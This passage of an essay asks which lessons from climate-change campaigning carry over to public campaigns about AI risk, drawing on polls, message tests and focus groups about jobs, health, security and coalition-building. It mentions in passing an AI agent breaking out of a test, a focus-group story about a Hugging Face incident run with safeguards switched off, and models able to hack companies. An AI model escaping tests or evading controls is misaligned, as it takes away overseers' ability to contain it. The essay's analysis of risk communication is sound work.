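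People worry less about themselves. In Annenberg's survey earlier in the year, 29 percent feared losing their own job or some of their hours because of AI. Blue Rose Research found that 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, only slightly more than the 52 percent concerned about a job loss for any reason. Most people seem to think the harm will fall on someone else or come later, which is how many saw warming when campaigners first began making arguments about health.

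AI campaigners, like climate campaigners, run a risk when they make claims that opponents can check. One video script that Blue Rose presents as an example says AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. If most people are still at work in 2031, opponents could use that claim against AI campaigners, as they used Solyndra and the map of 50 million climate refugees against climate campaigners.

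A bigger problem is that the remedies for job losses would not make a dangerous AI system less likely. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from job losses due to AI, 54 percent wanted it to make sure there were new jobs, and 17 percent preferred direct payments. The video's proposal is guaranteed work, health care and housing, paid for by companies and billionaires.

Closing a coal power station cuts soot and carbon dioxide together, so it helps both health and the climate. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities does nothing to protect a call-centre worker's job, and a model that passes every test may replace more workers than an unreliable one would. Slowing the development or use of AI could both protect jobs and make dangerous AI less likely, but it requires much more of governments than testing does. Voters who care about AI because of jobs may therefore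 be satisfied with a policy that leaves the greatest danger untouched, just as people worried about asthma may be satisfied with a filter that removes soot but not carbon dioxide.

Bundling policies might also work for AI. Job programmes made climate packages more popular without clearly losing Republican support, and the wish for new jobs is similarly bipartisan on AI, shared by 57 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 51 percent of Trump voters. A bill could combine safety tests with help for displaced workers. But these studies didn't test such a bundle, and a later Congress could keep the help for workers and drop the safety tests, or repeal both as part of a larger bill.

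### Health as a reason to build AI

The health argument mostly doesn't transfer to AI, because developers can use it to argue against slowing down. Each year of delay in cutting emissions led to deaths from dirty air, but delaying AI might also lead to deaths, because people expect it to improve medicine. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a veteran climate campaigner, observes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Medical research was the only one of 13 subjects on which more of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to do good than harm.

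Developers can also overdo this argument. Engagious played its focus groups a second, optimistic script, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health and long life.

Children's safety is the part of the health argument that campaigners can still use. Both parties expect AI to make children less safe online, and the theme did well in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. But these harms come from particular products, so lawmakers can respond by setting an age limit for chatbots without regulating the rest of the industry.

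The lesson from the Clean Air Act may transfer to AI risk. The word "health" in that old law had more effect than any message about asthma, so lawyers could look for existing statutes on product safety or consumer protection that already oblige an agency to act. The climate record also suggests that this approach has limits, since courts may refuse to extend an old law to a new risk and a new administration can reverse its use.

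### Security as a reason to race

The security argument about climate change did not imply a particular remedy, and defence ministries chose to protect their bases. The security argument about AI can support opposite policies. Someone who believes that powerful AI could decide a war may want governments to restrain it, or may want their own country to build it before a rival does.

American voters lean towards restraint over competition when pollsters make them choose. In Change Research's April poll, a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In Blue Rose's poll, 58 percent preferred helping workers and 20 percent preferred outcompeting the world, but the competition option also mentioned companies profiting while they eliminate American jobs, which few people would find attractive.

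The climate experiments give a reason to doubt that these majorities would hold up in a real campaign. Opponents will use the China argument against a particular bill and repeat it. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups already worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement as the answer.

An international agreement on AI would need both the United States and China, where support for international rules was weakest in a seven-country survey. Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between proposals for regulating AI, and in the other five countries they preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

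*Notes from the other existential risk* draws a hopeful lesson from China, which campaigners once saw as an obstacle to climate action and which now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. The paper also suggests that talk of an arms race may suit American companies that want to avoid regulation. But China had commercial reasons to build solar panels, while an agreement to hold back AI would require it to give something up.

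Security arguments tend to favour whatever a government already wants to do, and this applies as much to AI as to climate. Stronger export controls on AI chips were one of the six policies in Engagious' script. They would slow a rival without restricting any model an American company builds, which makes them the easiest policy for a security-minded politician to accept. A campaigner who wants limits at home would need to ask for those separately.

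### Findings about messages in general

Several climate findings depend less on the subject than on how people respond to short messages and party politics.

| Climate finding | Does it transfer to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A single message usually changes opinions by a few points | Probably | The larger shifts on AI come from studies without a control group or from questions close to the message |
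| People who agree often don't act | Probably | None of these AI studies reports an increase in action, and focus groups rarely linked jobs to politics |
| Specific programmes appeal more than a general aim | Probably | Conservatives in the dial tests accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation" |
| A party label can lose the other party's supporters | Probably | Voters use such labels on many subjects, and neither party owns AI safety yet |
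| Opposing messages can weaken support | Might | Many people distrust the industry's reassurances, but they have heard few organised attacks on AI safety |
| A military speaker has no proven advantage | Unknown | None of these studies tested one on AI |

The first row needs care. The 0.28-point effect that Hoes and Gilardi found is 7 percent of the 1-to-5 scale's range, more than the 1 to 4 points in the climate megastudy. Weaker pretreatment could explain the difference, but so could the close match between the headlines and the question. The headlines warned that AI might cause a catastrophe, and participants were asked whether it could. Climate messages also worked best on the claims they had just made. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, which used a ten-point scale, the effect was about 3 percent of the range and no longer significant after correction.

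Of these findings, campaigners can do most about the party label, and some may already be attaching one to AI. Blue Rose reviewed tests of more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. That helps Democratic candidates, but every successful advert of this kind also signals to Republicans that AI is a Democratic issue, as the name "Green New Deal" did for climate policy.

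Opponents are also organising. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to help candidates who favour AI development. Climate campaigners faced such opponents for decades, while the surveys on AI mostly cover people who haven't yet heard from them.

### What people who have compared the two movements advise

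*Notes from the other existential risk* recommends leading with everyday concerns. It says climate advocates relied for years on graphs, technical terms and fear, which produced denial and helplessness. It adds that AI campaigners now talk mainly about bioweapons, coups and cyberattacks, although a survey by Anthropic found that job loss was the most common worry, at 64 percent, and rogue AI the least common, at 27 percent.

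The essay's claim that personal arguments were "the way in all along" is stronger than the climate evidence supports. New arguments seldom beat the conventional one in direct comparisons, and Republicans' concern about warming fell during the years campaigners were using the new arguments.

Trippenbach and colleagues give a more detailed reason to start with everyday harms. They argue that concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one environmental agenda, and that concerns about AI could do the same. Public anger about a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use these measures against larger dangers.

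They concede that this spillover isn't automatic, and the climate record gives reason to take that seriously. Neither cleaner air nor flood walls required cutting carbon dioxide. Whether a measure against everyday harms also helps with catastrophic risk depends on what it covers. An age check on a companion chatbot does nothing about a model that can hack other companies. An independent audit might help, if the law requires auditors to look for dangerous abilities as well as harm to teenagers.

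Others would keep talking about the main risk. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses Hoes and Gilardi's experiments to argue that one worry about AI doesn't usually displace another. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" Bernauer and McGrath gave climate campaigners similar advice, and Skocpol urged them to explain the danger openly while offering families something concrete.

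Engagious' script follows a version of this approach. It begins with jobs, children and privacy, moves to the Hugging Face incident, then describes possible catastrophes and ends with specific policies. That order keeps extinction in the argument without requiring a sceptical listener to accept it at once. It also takes time, so it suits a focus group better than an advert that people scroll past.

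The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, objects to much of this. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to explain that people design and control AI, and to avoid both hype and stories that present AI as an unstoppable force. The institute thinks fear makes harm seem inevitable, so people see less point in regulation. It recommends examples from schools, hospitals and housing, and says communicators should never describe AI as having intentions of its own.

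The wording may matter less than FrameWorks expects. Hou and colleagues rewrote articles about AI with and without human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and compared the responses of more than 700 readers. The language had little or no immediate effect on readers' views about responsibility, loss of control or safety testing. Repeated exposure might still have an effect.

The advice could also narrow the subject. FrameWorks defines AI as a process that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions or support decisions. That definition fits a biased hiring tool, but it is hard to use to explain an AI agent that breaks out of a test. A campaign that followed the toolkit strictly could discuss discrimination in detail but would have almost no vocabulary for loss of control. The toolkit is also written for "progressive movements" and leads with social justice, which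 may strengthen a coalition on the left but signal to conservatives that the issue is partisan.

Some people doubt that a broad coalition is wise. According to Transformer, the writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement on AI would end up promoting simplistic or misguided proposals. Local opposition to data centres, which is large and growing, illustrates his concern. A company that can't build in one county may build in the next, and the models it trains will be no safer.

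Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks climate groups benefited from using varied tactics. Some tried to change public opinion while others bought shares in energy companies or ran local campaigns, but all wanted less warming. She is unsure whether people worried about copyright, jobs and extinction could agree on a shared goal like that. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, wants a movement open to all of them but says it must avoid the kind of partisan division seen over climate "at all costs".

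These writers also disagree about what a shocking incident can do. Engagious saw focus group participants change their minds within a single session after hearing the Hugging Face story. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns that hurricanes and floods rarely changed climate policy for long, because opponents explained them away and news coverage shifted to other subjects. Critics of the alarm over Hugging Face had already pointed out that the test ran with safeguards deliberately switched off. Both could be right, since a story that persuades people in an hour-long focus group may lose its effect during the months it takes to pass a law. A movement that already has members and a bill ready can use those months better than one that starts recruiting after the incident.

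The essay also expresses regret that climate campaigners once treated adaptation as surrender. Some AI researchers similarly argue for helping society withstand advanced AI, because preventing dangerous systems gets harder as more developers become able to build them. Better cyber defences, for example, would be useful no matter who attacks. Adaptation is a poor substitute for prevention only when a danger would leave nobody to adapt, so the campaigners most worried about extinction have the strongest reason to keep asking for prevention as well.

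People communicating AI risk may need to persuade fewer people than climate campaigners did. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen states control the most advanced AI. An agreement among them could matter more than any change in how the public shops or travels. But those companies know how much they stand to lose, and politicians have little reason to confront them if the public agrees in surveys but doesn't act.
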